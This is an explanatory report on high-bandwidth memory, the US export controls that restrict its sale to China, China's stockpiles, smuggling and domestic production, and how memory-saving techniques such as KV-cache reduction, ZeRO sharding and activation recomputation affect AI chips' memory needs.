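# Can memory-saving AI techniques offset US export controls on high-bandwidth memory?

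## What is high-bandwidth memory, and why do AI models need it?

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of memory chips stacked vertically and placed beside a processor, which can read them far faster than ordinary memory. All the leading chips for training and running large AI models use HBM. Three companies, Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States, compete for the world market (Wang, 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron face HBM4 race*).

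The United States has restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China since December 2024. Since then, Chinese laboratories, especially DeepSeek, have published methods that let models train and run with much less memory. Whether these methods can offset the restriction depends on what HBM does in an AI system and whether each method reduces the space data takes up in memory, the time spent reading it, or both.

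### Inside an accelerator

An accelerator is a processor built for AI work, together with its attached memory. The logic die, a single piece of silicon, does the arithmetic, and the HBM stacks sit next to it. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, both rest on an interposer, usually a slab of silicon with dense copper wiring that carries data between them. A logic die cannot be much larger than 850 square millimetres, so newer designs put several side by side. NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerator has two large logic dies and eight HBM stacks.

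Each stack typically holds eight or twelve layers of DRAM, the same basic kind of memory that laptops and servers use, on top of a base die. Vertical connections through the silicon carry power and signals between layers. Patel, Xie and Bennett (2025), in *Scaling the Memory Wall*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, count more than a thousand wires between the processor and one stack of HBM3E, a recent generation. A circuit board cannot carry wires that close together, so the interposer carries them instead. The stack also has to sit right at the edge of the logic die to keep delay and energy use down. Only two of the die's four edges are free for memory, so manufacturers build upwards.

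HBM is hard to produce. Its vertical connections take up area that could otherwise store data. SK Hynix's HBM3 holds 0.16 gigabits per square millimetre, while a DDR4 chip from the same company holds 0.296. Every layer also adds a bond that can fail. If 99 percent of bonds succeed, only about 92 percent of stacks with eight bonds have no failed bonds, and the share falls as stacks get taller. A country can therefore have a thriving memory industry and still lack HBM. Chinese memory makers are having a record year, according to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026), but none of them yet makes HBM in volume.

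### Why HBM is fast

The usual alternatives to HBM are DDR, the memory in servers and desktop computers, and LPDDR, a lower-power type common in phones. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) gives approximate figures comparing typical units of each with a stack of HBM4, the newest generation of HBM.

| One unit | Capacity | Bandwidth | Power | Read latency |
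|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM4 stack | 48 GB | 1,638 GB/s | 40 W | 10–100 ns |
| DDR5 module | 64 GB | 51 GB/s | 12 W | 10–100 ns |
| LPDDR5 module | 16 GB | 51 GB/s | 3 W | 10–100 ns |

As the last column shows, HBM answers a single request for data no faster than a server's ordinary memory does. Its individual wires are no faster either, since all three units in this comparison send 6.4 billion bits a second down each data line. The HBM4 stack has 32 times the bandwidth of the DDR5 module because it has 2,048 data lines instead of 64. (The HBM4 standard allows somewhat faster lines, for up to 2 terabytes a second per stack, according to the announcement on Business Wire.) Matching one stack with DDR5 would take 32 modules, which would draw nearly 400 watts and need room for all their wiring.

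Memory capacity is how many gigabytes a chip can hold, and it is easily confused with memory bandwidth, which is how many gigabytes the chip can read each second. Capacity is like a warehouse's floor area, which limits how much it can store, and bandwidth is like the number of loading doors, which limits how fast goods can leave.

Designers can adjust capacity and bandwidth separately, up to a point. Adding layers to a stack increases capacity, while adding stacks around the processor increases both. For example, according to *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise* (Wang, 2026), NVIDIA is reportedly moving a coming accelerator from twelve-layer stacks to eight-layer ones. The shorter stacks store a third less if they use the same chips, but the number of data lines leaving each stack does not depend on its height.

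The table also suggests that a shortage of capacity is easier to work around than a shortage of bandwidth. A DDR5 module holds more data than the HBM4 stack, so a system that needs only capacity could use DDR5 instead, but bandwidth is much harder to get from other kinds of memory.

### What fills the memory during training

A model is a very long list of numbers, its weights, and training adjusts them a little at a time. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, a Microsoft paper on fitting large models into limited memory, worked out what the hardware has to hold meanwhile. In the common setup they describe, each weight brings with it:

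- 2 bytes for the weight itself;
- 2 bytes for its gradient, which indicates in which direction and how strongly to change the weight;
- 12 bytes of optimizer data, made up of a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages over past gradients. Adam, a standard rule for updating weights, uses the averages to choose the size of each change.

That comes to 16 bytes per weight, eight times what the weights alone occupy. GPT-2, an early model with 1.5 billion weights, takes up 3 GB when stored and at least 24 GB in training. At the same rate, a model with 70 billion weights needs 1,120 GB, the combined memory of fourteen NVIDIA H100 accelerators with 80 GB each.

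Training also has to store activations, the intermediate results that each layer of the model produces, because they are needed again to calculate the gradients. Their size grows with the amount of text in each training step. Rajbhandari and colleagues report that training GPT-2 on 32 passages at a time, each about a thousand tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), produces about 60 GB of activations, twenty times the size of the weights. They also saw some very large training runs fail for lack of memory with over 30 percent of it still free, because the free space was in scattered pieces.

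Capacity is usually a tighter constraint than bandwidth in this kind of training. Patel and colleagues note that the chip does a great deal of arithmetic with each number it reads, so arithmetic limits speed more often than bandwidth does. But they add that reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and learns from their grades, now makes up a large part of training, and producing those answers is the same work as serving users.

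### What fills it in use

Once training ends, the gradients, the optimizer data and nearly all the activations can be deleted from memory. The weights stay, and running the model adds the KV cache.

The cache exists because of attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the ones before it. In every layer, the model computes three short lists of numbers for each token, called its query, key and value. It compares the newest token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens, and the closer a key matches, the more that token's value contributes to the result. Each layer runs several such comparisons in parallel, in units called heads. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change, so the system stores them in the KV cache instead of recomputing them for each new token.

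A model answers in two stages. During prefill, it reads the whole prompt at once and fills the cache. During decode, it writes the answer one token at a time. The decode steps cannot run in parallel because each token depends on the one before.

Each new token passes through every layer, so a conventional model uses all its weights at every decode step, and the logic die can't hold them between steps. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, puts one layer of a 70-billion-weight model at about 1.75 GB and the fast memory on the processor at 50 MB. The processor therefore has to read the weights from HBM again for each token. It also has to read the whole KV cache, because standard attention compares the new query with every stored key and draws on every stored value.

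*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek staff about their own model, describes how the cache saves an enormous amount of repeated arithmetic but leaves the multiplication of large matrices by single vectors. This involves very little calculation for each byte read, so memory bandwidth becomes the main bottleneck.

DeepSeek-V3 also doesn't use every weight for every token. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which divides many of its weights into groups and sends each token through only a few of them. It has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion per token. For a single user, this reduces the weight data read per token by a factor of about 18. It doesn't reduce the memory capacity needed, because the next token may need any of the groups, so all of them have to stay in memory.

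### How large the cache gets

The size of the KV cache follows from a few dimensions of the model:

**cache in bytes = 2 × layers × KV heads × head width × tokens × bytes per number**

The factor of 2 is there because the model stores both a key and a value. KV heads are the attention heads that have their own keys and values, and the head width is the length of each key or value.

Meta's openly available Llama-3-70B, for example, has 80 layers and 8 KV heads, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), and its head width is 128. At 2 bytes per number, one token takes 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, about a third of a megabyte. At 128,000 tokens, roughly the length of a thick book, the cache reaches about 42 GB. Singh (2026) derives the same figure in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, give 42.9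 GB for the same model because they take 128K to mean 131,072 tokens.

Llama-3-70B already reduces the size of its cache with grouped-query attention (GQA), in which each group of eight query heads shares one set of keys and values. If each of its 64 query heads had a separate set, the same cache would be eight times as large, at about 336 GB. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention (MLA) goes further by storing one short compressed vector per token and layer instead of full keys and values.

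Even with GQA, the cache can need more memory than the weights. The weights of Llama-3-70B take 140 GB at 2 bytes each, so the model does not fit on one 80 GB H100. Two H100s have 160 GB, which leaves at most 20 GB for caches, or about 61,000 tokens across all users. Ten users with 128,000 tokens each would need 419 GB of cache, about three times the size of the weights.

### Operations per byte

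Either memory bandwidth or arithmetic speed can limit a chip, depending on how many operations it performs on each byte it reads. Engineers call this ratio arithmetic intensity. During decode for a single user, each two-byte weight is used in one multiplication and one addition, so the intensity is about 1 operation per byte.

An H100 could do far more than that. NVIDIA lists its memory bandwidth as 3.35 terabytes a second and its 16-bit arithmetic as 1,979 trillion operations a second, but the second figure assumes a shortcut for matrices in which half the entries are zero. Without the shortcut, the rate is about 989 trillion. Dividing that by the bandwidth gives roughly 295 operations per byte. This is the chip's ridge point, the arithmetic intensity above which speed is limited by arithmetic rather than bandwidth. Singh calculates similar ridge points for newer hardware, 281 for NVIDIA's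 B200 and 247 for AMD's MI300X.

Decode at an intensity of 1 therefore uses about a third of one percent of the H100's arithmetic capacity. For each token, two H100s need at least 21 milliseconds to read the 140 GB of Llama-3-70B, but only about 0.07 milliseconds to do the calculations. That caps the speed for one user at about 48 tokens a second, before counting the time spent on the cache or on communication between the chips. Doubling the memory bandwidth would double this cap, but doubling the number of arithmetic units would not raise it.

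Prefill is limited mainly by how fast the chip can do arithmetic, so slower memory does much less harm. With a prompt of 4,000 tokens, the chip uses each weight 4,000 times per read from memory, which gives an arithmetic intensity in the thousands. Many operators therefore run prefill and decode on different machines, and Huawei has even designed an Ascend accelerator for prefill around slower memory, according to Epoch AI.

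### What batching can and cannot share

Operators use batching to avoid leaving more than 99 percent of an expensive chip idle. They run many users' decode steps together, so the chip reads each weight once and applies it to every user's current token. With 32 users, the chip performs 32 operations per byte of weights it reads, instead of 1.

Erdil captures the effect in a simple model of a single device and short texts, where the caches are small enough to ignore. The time per step is whichever of two times is longer:

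- reading the weights: *p* × *N* / *B*
- doing the arithmetic: 2 × *N* × *b* / *C*

Here *N* is the number of weights, *p* the number of bytes per weight, *B* the memory bandwidth, *C* the number of operations per second and *b* the number of users in the batch. The two times are equal when *b* = *p* × *C* / (2 × *B*). With 2-byte weights, this simplifies to *C* / *B*, which is again the ridge point, so on an H100 the times are equal at about 295 users. Adding users barely affects response speed until the batch reaches that size, after which each additional user slows down everyone's answers.

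Long texts spoil this picture, because each user has a separate cache. Thirty-two users mean 32 caches to read, and each one serves only its owner's next token. The arithmetic grows with the batch but so does the reading, and the ratio stays put. For Llama-3-70B it stays at 8 operations per byte of cache, thanks to the eight query heads that share each set of keys and values. (Users whose prompts begin with the same text can share that part of the cache, but not the rest.)

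Singh calculates the context length at which reading the caches takes more bandwidth than reading the weights. For one user of Llama-3-70B, it is about 427,000 tokens. For a batch of 32 users it is 13,400 tokens each, and for the ideal batch of 295 users it is around 1,400 each, or a few pages of text. At 128,000 tokens each, no batch size can raise the overall intensity above about 11 operations per byte, a twenty-sixth of what the H100 needs to keep its arithmetic units busy. These figures are calculated from specifications, and real systems run somewhat slower, but the basic result seems unlikely to change for a model of this design.

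Memory capacity runs out well before that. The caches of 295 users at 128,000 tokens each would fill 12.4 terabytes, the memory of about 155 H100s. A chip with too little capacity has to serve small batches, so it uses its bandwidth to reread the weights for only a few users at a time. Shrinking the cache makes room for more users and reduces the time it takes to read at each step.

### One chip's needs and a country's supply

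Export controls limit how many HBM stacks a country's chip makers can obtain. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before the December 2024 controls took effect, enough for 1 to 2 million of Huawei's Ascend chips. It considers HBM the main limit on how many accelerators Huawei can make.

A laboratory that halves the size of its caches can serve more users on the chips it has, but it does not gain any more chips. To make more chips from the same supply of high-bandwidth memory, a designer would have to put fewer memory stacks on each one, which would reduce both capacity and bandwidth. The H100 has five stacks, each providing 16 GB of capacity and 670 GB/s of bandwidth, so removing one would cut both by a fifth. A technique that saved only space could make the remaining 64 GB sufficient, but the chip would still read its memory a fifth more slowly.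 Decode would therefore slow down unless the technique also cut the number of bytes read at each step.

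## What do the December 2024 controls restrict, and how much HBM does China still get?

The controls restrict HBM stacks sold on their own. Once a manufacturer has packaged a stack with a processor, a separate set of rules applies to the finished chip. Since the controls took effect, China has relied on stacks it had already bought, smuggled stacks and a small domestic output. Huawei has also turned to a different kind of memory for about half of the chips it is expected to make in 2026.

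### What the rule covers

The restriction comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The Bureau is the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. Its rule took effect on 2 December 2024 and added an item numbered 3A090.c to the list of controlled goods. The item is defined by a ratio:

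**memory bandwidth density = bandwidth in GB/s ÷ area of the stack or package in mm²**

The control covers any memory with a bandwidth above 2 GB/s per square millimetre. According to the Bureau, every HBM stack then in production exceeded this limit, and the margin is wide. One of the H100's stacks delivers 670 GB/s, so it would need an area of at least 335 mm² to avoid the control. An HBM4 stack running at the standard's full 2 TB/s would need about 1,000 mm², which is larger than the largest logic die. Ordinary memory is far below the limit. A DDR5 module delivers 51 GB/s, so it would be covered only if its area were less than 26 mm².

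The Bureau chose a ratio because a limit on bandwidth alone would have been easy to avoid. Suppliers could have sold smaller, slower stacks, and chip designers could have used more of them at little extra cost. The definition also covers memory that doesn't follow the industry's HBM standard.

*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis analysis by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), describes the rule as covering anything more advanced than HBM2E, an older generation of HBM. The Bureau's text does not exempt HBM2E. The difference matters because Samsung's HBM2E makes up most of the stockpile that China built before the deadline.

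Exporters need a licence to send these stacks to Macau or any country under a US arms embargo, including China. They also need one to supply a Chinese-headquartered company elsewhere. The Bureau presumes it will refuse applications to supply Chinese-owned buyers and approve those to supply the Chinese operations of companies based outside the embargoed countries.

Samsung and SK Hynix are South Korean, so a rule limited to goods shipped from the United States would have missed most of the market. The Bureau therefore used a foreign direct product rule, under which the United States claims authority over certain goods made abroad with American technology, software or tools. The rule applies widely because chip factories worldwide commonly use American tools.

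The only licence exception covers stacks below 3.3 GB/s per square millimetre, and only companies headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries can use it. The finished chip's designer has to buy the stacks directly, the seller has to ship them straight to the packaging plant, and distributors can't take part. The finished chip must also stay below the performance thresholds for controlled processors, with a narrow exemption for some work at allied-owned plants. If the plant belongs to neither an American nor an allied company, it has to return the packaged chips to the exporter, who counts the stacks inside. If the count is off by more than 1 percent, the exporter can't ship more stacks until it has resolved the discrepancy.

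A temporary general licence covers some HBM that passes through Chinese supply chains on its way to customers elsewhere. The 2024 rule set the licence to expire on 31 December 2026.

### Why the Bureau restricted memory

The Bureau argues that faster processors need matching increases in memory capacity and bandwidth, for both training and using AI, or much of their arithmetic power is wasted. On security, it argues that advanced AI could aid military and intelligence work, cyberattacks and mass surveillance, and could help people without expert training develop weapons of mass destruction.

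The Bureau also wanted the HBM controls "to slow PRC attempts to indigenize advanced AI chip production". Chinese AI chips depended on imported HBM. Cutting off only finished NVIDIA chips would have done little to slow Chinese production, since Huawei could have kept buying Korean memory for its own chips.

The same rule makes it harder for China to produce HBM itself. The United States already restricted sales of equipment to Chinese factories that make advanced chips, but it judged DRAM factories by how fine their circuits were, so a factory could stack older DRAM without triggering the restrictions. The new definition covers any DRAM with more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre, calculated by dividing the whole stack's capacity by its footprint. A single layer of SK Hynix's HBM3 holds 0.16 gigabits per square millimetre, but eight layers together reach 1.28. The Bureau also added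 controls on machines that etch the holes for a stack's vertical connections.

### Memory inside a finished chip

Item 3A090.c excludes a package that contains both HBM and a processor if its main function is processing. The exclusion doesn't cover an HBM stack with only its base die, because that die only controls the memory. Whether a finished accelerator is restricted depends on its total processing performance, which combines the speed of its arithmetic with the length of the numbers it handles, and on that performance per square millimetre.

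The Bureau reasoned that the controls on finished chips were already sufficient, because any chip powerful enough to cause concern needs a licence, and its memory can't go to China without that licence. The 2024 rule was meant to stop loose HBM stacks from reaching Chinese designers who could attach them to their own processors.

This works as long as the memory stays in the chip and a chip with a weak processor is harmless. Neither is certain, because people can remove the memory, and an accelerator with modest arithmetic power can still be very good at decode, where bandwidth limits speed. NVIDIA's H20, designed for the Chinese market, has much less arithmetic power than the H100, but it has 96 GB of HBM and reads it at 4 TB/s, faster than the H100's 3.35 TB/s.

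US officials later considered memory when restricting some finished chips. In April 2025 the government told NVIDIA that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, or any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth or the speed of its links to other chips. Sales stopped for a time, but Patel and colleagues write that by September the administration had agreed to let NVIDIA resume selling to China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to Chinese shipments of rare earths and magnets.

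In January 2026 the Bureau replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for somewhat stronger chips, provided their total processing performance is below 21,000 and their memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s. NVIDIA's H200, at about 15,800 and 4,800 GB/s, meets both limits. The bandwidth limit affects how the Bureau reviews applications for chips that already need a licence. It doesn't bring weaker chips under control because of their memory.

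*HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026), an article for The Next Web, reports that US controls on HBM still excluded memory packaged with a processor in November 2026. The rules banned exports of HBM on its own, but whether a package could be exported depended on its processor.

### The stockpile

Exporters did not have to comply with the HBM controls until 31 December 2024, four weeks after the announcement. The press had been reporting for months before the announcement that restrictions were coming. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung sold China 11.4 million HBM stacks directly, 7 million of them between the announcement and the deadline. They say Samsung had failed to get its HBM into Western accelerators and had plenty to sell.

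Estimates of the total range from about 10 million to 13 million stacks, but they are best read as variants of one estimate rather than as separate counts that confirm each other. The 11.4 million figure covers only Samsung's direct sales. Other suppliers and routes bring the total to 13 million, enough for about 1.6 million Ascend 910C chips with eight stacks each. Epoch AI gives a figure of more than 10 million in its main text but uses 13 million in its calculations, and assumes that 80 percent of those, or 10.4 million, went to Huawei.

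Epoch AI also estimates how much HBM was left at the start of 2026. By its count, Huawei had used HBM in about 300,000 Ascend 910B chips, with 64 GB each, and 610,000 Ascend 910C chips, with 128 GB each. At 16 GB a stack, those chips contain about 6.1 million stacks. If a fifth of the memory is lost in packaging, Huawei would have used 7.6 million stacks. That leaves 2.8 million, enough for another 280,000 Ascend 910C chips at the same loss rate.

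The remainder is sensitive to the assumptions because it is a small difference between two large numbers. If Huawei had received 70 percent of the stockpile instead of 80, it would have had enough left for only about 150,000 chips. If packaging had succeeded 90 percent of the time, it would have had enough left for about 410,000. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

### Smuggling

Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled HBM. Epoch AI bases its estimate on the monthly revenue of two Samsung distributors that analysts suspect of supplying China. It treats revenue above the usual level as sales of smuggled HBM, converts it to memory at $15 per gigabyte and assigns 80 percent to Huawei. Epoch calls the result highly speculative. Patel and colleagues, who had written about the same distributors, believed in September 2025 that this trade had stopped, because the distributors' revenues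 had returned to normal, but they warned that there could be other sources.

The Information's *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea*, published in November 2026, describes smugglers who use the exclusion for packaged memory by having HBM attached to processors too weak to need a licence. According to Stan's summary, Huawei has told some customers that the upcoming Ascend 960DT accelerator will run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and has asked some of them to find the memory themselves. Samsung and SK Hynix say they comply with the export rules, and SK Hynix says it has not supplied Huawei since 2020.

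A Shenzhen broker cited in the same report said that one unit of HBM3E cost several hundred dollars in China a year earlier and now costs about $4,000. The price comes from one unnamed person, and TechRadar criticised the report for relying on anonymous dealers and giving no shipment volumes, seizures or company names. The Information itself says that the full extent of the smuggling is unclear.

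Still, the price is worth comparing with Epoch AI's assumption. HBM3E stacks commonly hold 24 or 36 GB, which at $15 per gigabyte would cost $360 or $540. That fits the broker's account of the previous year. A price of $4,000 would be roughly seven to eleven times as high, so the same spending would buy far less memory. (Distributors may collect only part of what the final buyer pays, so Epoch AI's volumes need not fall by the full factor.)

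Epoch AI's model has four 24 GB stacks in each Ascend 950DT, Huawei's 2026 accelerator for decode. At the broker's price, those stacks would cost $16,000, compared with the roughly $20,000 Epoch AI assumes for the whole accelerator. If buyers are paying that much, HBM is extremely scarce in China and some customers have few alternatives, but a single quotation can't establish how many buyers are paying it.

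### Chinese production

China's main hope for making its own HBM is ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), the country's leading DRAM maker. Reports on its progress in 2026 can look contradictory, partly because they use "production" for different stages.

In August, The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT was making HBM3E in small quantities. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* gives 2027 as a possible date for mass production. Risk production is an early run made before the manufacturer has fully proved the process.

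Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters in late October that CXMT planned to start producing HBM3E even though as little as 20 percent of its chips were usable (*China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, 2026). Popa (2026), summarising the Reuters report in *CXMT to start AI memory production*, writes that production would start within two months at a yield of 20 to 30 percent, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix. At those yields, CXMT has to process 2.3 to 3.5 times as much material as SK Hynix for each usable chip.

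A company would not normally start commercial production with yields this low. *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, 2026) attributes CXMT's decision to China's memory shortage. CXMT is also trying to expand despite restrictions on imports of critical equipment.

All of this is consistent with Downing's observation in late November that China still had no HBM in volume, since CXMT was not due to start regular production until around the end of the year. Huawei sells accelerators with memory under its own brand but has not named the manufacturer, so the branding is weak evidence of how much HBM Chinese factories can make.

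A second Chinese company, XMC, is starting to produce HBM. Epoch AI assumes that XMC makes a tenth as much as CXMT and sells all of it to Huawei, but the actual output could be quite different.

Equipment controls have slowed CXMT but not stopped it. It stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024, according to Patel and colleagues, and could still buy advanced machines for making vertical connections from Japanese suppliers. As of September 2025, the US government had not put CXMT on its Entity List, which would have subjected the company to stricter licensing. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to increase the number of wafers (the silicon discs on which chips are made) it devotes to HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 and 100,000 a month at the end of 2028. How much memory those wafers produce will depend on how quickly yields improve.

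### Huawei's chips in 2026

Epoch AI combines these sources to estimate how many accelerators Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, can make in 2026. Its median estimate is 1.5 million, in line with a Wall Street Journal report on how many Huawei expected to ship. The gigabytes in the last column are the number of chips multiplied by the memory in each.

| Source of memory | Accelerator | Chips | HBM per chip | Total HBM |
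|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-HBM memory | Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | none | none |
| Stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025 | Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 128 GB | 55 million GB |
| CXMT and XMC | Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | 96 GB | 23 million GB |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | 96 GB | 8 million GB |

Half of the chips therefore contain no HBM. Epoch AI takes the number of these chips from a report of Huawei's shipping plans. It infers from the accelerator's specifications and a purported photograph that its memory resembles LPDDR, which CXMT makes in large amounts.

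The 430,000 chips in the second row include the 280,000 that the remaining stockpile could support. Epoch AI adds 150,000 because it assumes that memory smuggled in 2025 went into that year's chips and left more of the stockpile for 2026. About 73 percent of the HBM in the table is foreign, and most of that comes from a stockpile that Huawei can't legally refill.

The model bases domestic HBM supply on SemiAnalysis's estimates of CXMT's wafer production. It assumes that Huawei gets 75 percent of the output and that five months pass between starting a wafer and finishing an accelerator. It also assumes that every 950DT made in 2026 has 96 GB of memory, although Huawei also lists a 144 GB version. If Huawei made only the larger version, the same memory would supply a third fewer chips.

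The autumn reports make the figure of 240,000 look optimistic. That many accelerators would need 960,000 working stacks, plus extra to cover packaging losses. With a five-month delay, the production run that Reuters described could not reach finished accelerators until 2027, so the stacks would have to come from earlier output. Older HBM could not easily replace them, because a standard HBM3 stack delivers about 819 GB/s, and four would fall short of the 4 TB/s that Huawei lists for the 950DT. But even without any domestic HBM, Huawei's total would be 1.26 million, because the other three sources are much larger.

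The table leaves out other Chinese chip designers and the HBM inside imported accelerators. The second omission could become important because an H200 contains 141 GB, so every 100,000 sold to China would bring in about 14 million GB, a sixth of all the HBM in Huawei's estimated output for the year. US decisions on accelerator exports can therefore change China's access to HBM even if the rule on HBM stacks sold separately stays the same.

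### The 2025 forecast

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues predicted that HBM supply would limit Huawei's chip production more than processor supply would. They expected China to run out of foreign HBM by the end of the year and CXMT to make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910C chips. Without more foreign memory, they wrote, Huawei would make fewer Ascend chips in 2026 than the 805,000 they expected for 2025, but with unlimited HBM it could make more than 5 million.

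They also pointed to China's priorities in trade talks, where Chinese officials had asked the United States to relax its restrictions on HBM but had not asked for advanced lithography machines or better access to the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC.

Their forecast for domestic HBM has held up fairly well. Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips is slightly below their range, although the comparison is rough because the 950DT uses fewer, larger stacks than the 910C. Some of the agreement is to be expected, since both rely on SemiAnalysis's wafer figures. The reports of poor yields are better evidence because they come from other sources, and they suggest that the forecast was, if anything, too high.

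Patel and colleagues' forecast for the total number of chips looks much too low. If Epoch AI is right, Huawei's output will nearly double in 2026 instead of falling. The stockpile lasted longer than they expected, which explains part of the difference, and smuggling explains a little more. But the largest part is the 750,000 accelerators without HBM. Patel and colleagues had considered slower memory but dismissed it as unsuitable for training leading language models with modern reinforcement learning or for serving models on a large scale. Huawei used it anyway, in a chip intended for prefill.

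## How do sharded optimizers and activation recomputation reduce the memory needed for training?

During training, chips fill much of their memory with duplicate copies of the same numbers and with intermediate results that they could recalculate. A sharded optimizer removes duplicates by storing only a share of those numbers on each chip. Activation recomputation discards intermediate results and recalculates them when needed. Both methods are several years old, and DeepSeek and Huawei have adapted them for their largest models.

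Standard mixed-precision training with the Adam optimizer takes 16 bytes of memory per weight, not counting activations. For DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, that would be about 10.7 TB: 1.34 TB for the weights, 1.34 TB for the gradients and 8.05 TB for the optimizer data. DeepSeek trained the model on NVIDIA's H800, which has 80 GB of memory, so it would take 135 of these chips to hold one copy of all three.

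### Removing the duplicates

The simplest way to train on many chips is data parallelism, in which every chip holds a complete copy of the model and its optimizer data but processes different text. At each step, the chips average their gradients so that the copies stay identical. A cluster of 2,048 chips would need to store 2,048 copies of the same 10.7 TB, and no single chip could hold even one.

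Rajbhandari and colleagues designed ZeRO (Zero Redundancy Optimizer) to remove these copies in three stages, each adding to the savings of the one before.

- Stage 1 splits the optimizer data. Each chip updates only its own share of the weights, and the chips then send each other the results so that all of them have the full model again.
- Stage 2 also splits the gradients. A chip needs averaged gradients only for the weights it updates, so it can delete the rest as soon as it has passed them on.
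- Stage 3 also splits the weights. The chips assemble each layer just before they use it and delete the borrowed parts afterwards.

Simple formulas give the memory per chip for *N* weights and *D* chips. The table applies them to the example, using 2,048 chips and 2 bytes for each number the chips exchange.

| Method | Bytes per chip | Memory per chip | Data exchanged per chip and step |
|---|---|---|---|
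| Data parallelism | 16*N* | 10,736 GB | 2.7 TB |
| ZeRO stage 1 | 4*N* + 12*N*/*D* | 2,688 GB | 2.7 TB |
| ZeRO stage 2 | 2*N* + 14*N*/*D* | 1,347 GB | 2.7 TB |
| ZeRO stage 3 | 16*N*/*D* | 5.2 GB | 4.0 TB |

Stages 1 and 2 of ZeRO add no traffic between chips. In ordinary data parallelism, the chips add up their gradients and then distribute the totals, and each step moves as many numbers as the model has weights. Stages 1 and 2 distribute updated weights instead of gradient totals, which takes the same amount of data. Stage 3 increases traffic by 50% because the chips have to assemble the weights twice, once for the forward pass (running the model on the text) and once for the backward pass (working out the gradients).

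The 5.2 GB in the last row also excludes working space. An average layer of this model has 11 billion weights, so a chip that assembles a whole layer needs another 22 GB while using the layer.

PyTorch, the most widely used software for training models, offers its own version of stage 3, called Fully Sharded Data Parallel (FSDP). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes how it handles each layer:

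1. In the forward pass, the chips gather the layer's weights, run their own text through the layer and discard the weights they don't own.
2. In the backward pass, they gather the weights again and calculate gradients.
3. They add up the gradients across chips, leaving each chip with the totals for its own share, and discard the borrowed weights.

FSDP is now a routine tool, and PyTorch's training library uses its second version by default. That version needed 7 percent less memory than the first in a test on a 7-billion-weight model, according to *TorchTitan* (2024).

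ZeRO dates from 2019, when a typical training chip had 32 GB of memory and ordinary data parallelism ran out of space at about 1.4 billion weights. Rajbhandari and colleagues calculated that stage 3 could fit a trillion-weight model on 1,024 chips, but expected training to take more than a year. So they began with the first two stages and trained models of around 100 billion weights on 400 chips. Between 64 and 400 chips, doubling the number of chips more than doubled training speed, because each chip had more free memory and could process more text at a time.

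### Why the largest models need other methods too

Stage 3 saves the most memory, but it depends on fast links between chips. The NVIDIA paper *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues, 2022) describes this kind of sharding as less efficient than splitting up the model's calculations, hard to scale to large numbers of chips, and better suited to fine-tuning existing models on limited hardware.

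The links inside DeepSeek's servers carried 160 GB a second, and the links between servers carried 50 GB a second, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Even at the faster rate, exchanging 4.0 TB would take about 25 seconds per step. DeepSeek processed about 63 million tokens in a full-sized step. Training takes roughly six operations per token for each weight in use, so the arithmetic would take about 7 seconds at the H800's rated 16-bit speed. Real systems run well below their rated speed, but exchanging the weights would probably still take longer than the arithmetic.

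A mixture-of-experts model makes this worse, because the chips would have to gather all 671 billion weights even though each token uses only 37 billion. DeepSeek instead leaves the experts where they are and sends the tokens to them, which moves much less data.

### Recalculating activations

Sharding the weights, gradients and optimizer data doesn't reduce the memory needed for activations, which the chips normally store until the backward pass reaches the layer that produced them.

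Korthikanti and colleagues worked out how much space this takes in a conventional transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models:

**activation bytes per layer = *s* × *b* × *h* × (34 + 5 × *a* × *s* / *h*)**

Here *s* is the number of tokens in each passage, *b* is the number of passages a chip processes at once, *h* is the model's width (how many numbers represent each token between layers) and *a* is the number of attention heads. Most values take 2 bytes.

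The 34 covers the inputs and outputs of the layer's matrix multiplications and a few smaller items. The second term comes from attention, where each head produces a table with a score for every pair of tokens, so the table grows with the square of the passage length. In this setup, the chips keep 5 bytes per entry because they store the scores before and after a step that randomly blanks out some of them, plus a record of which ones.

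Full activation recomputation stores only the input to each layer, at 2 × *s* × *b* × *h* bytes, and runs the layer again during the backward pass. Selective recomputation recalculates only the attention scores and the results of the steps that use them. These values take up a lot of memory but need little arithmetic per number, so discarding them saves a lot of memory and adds little computation.

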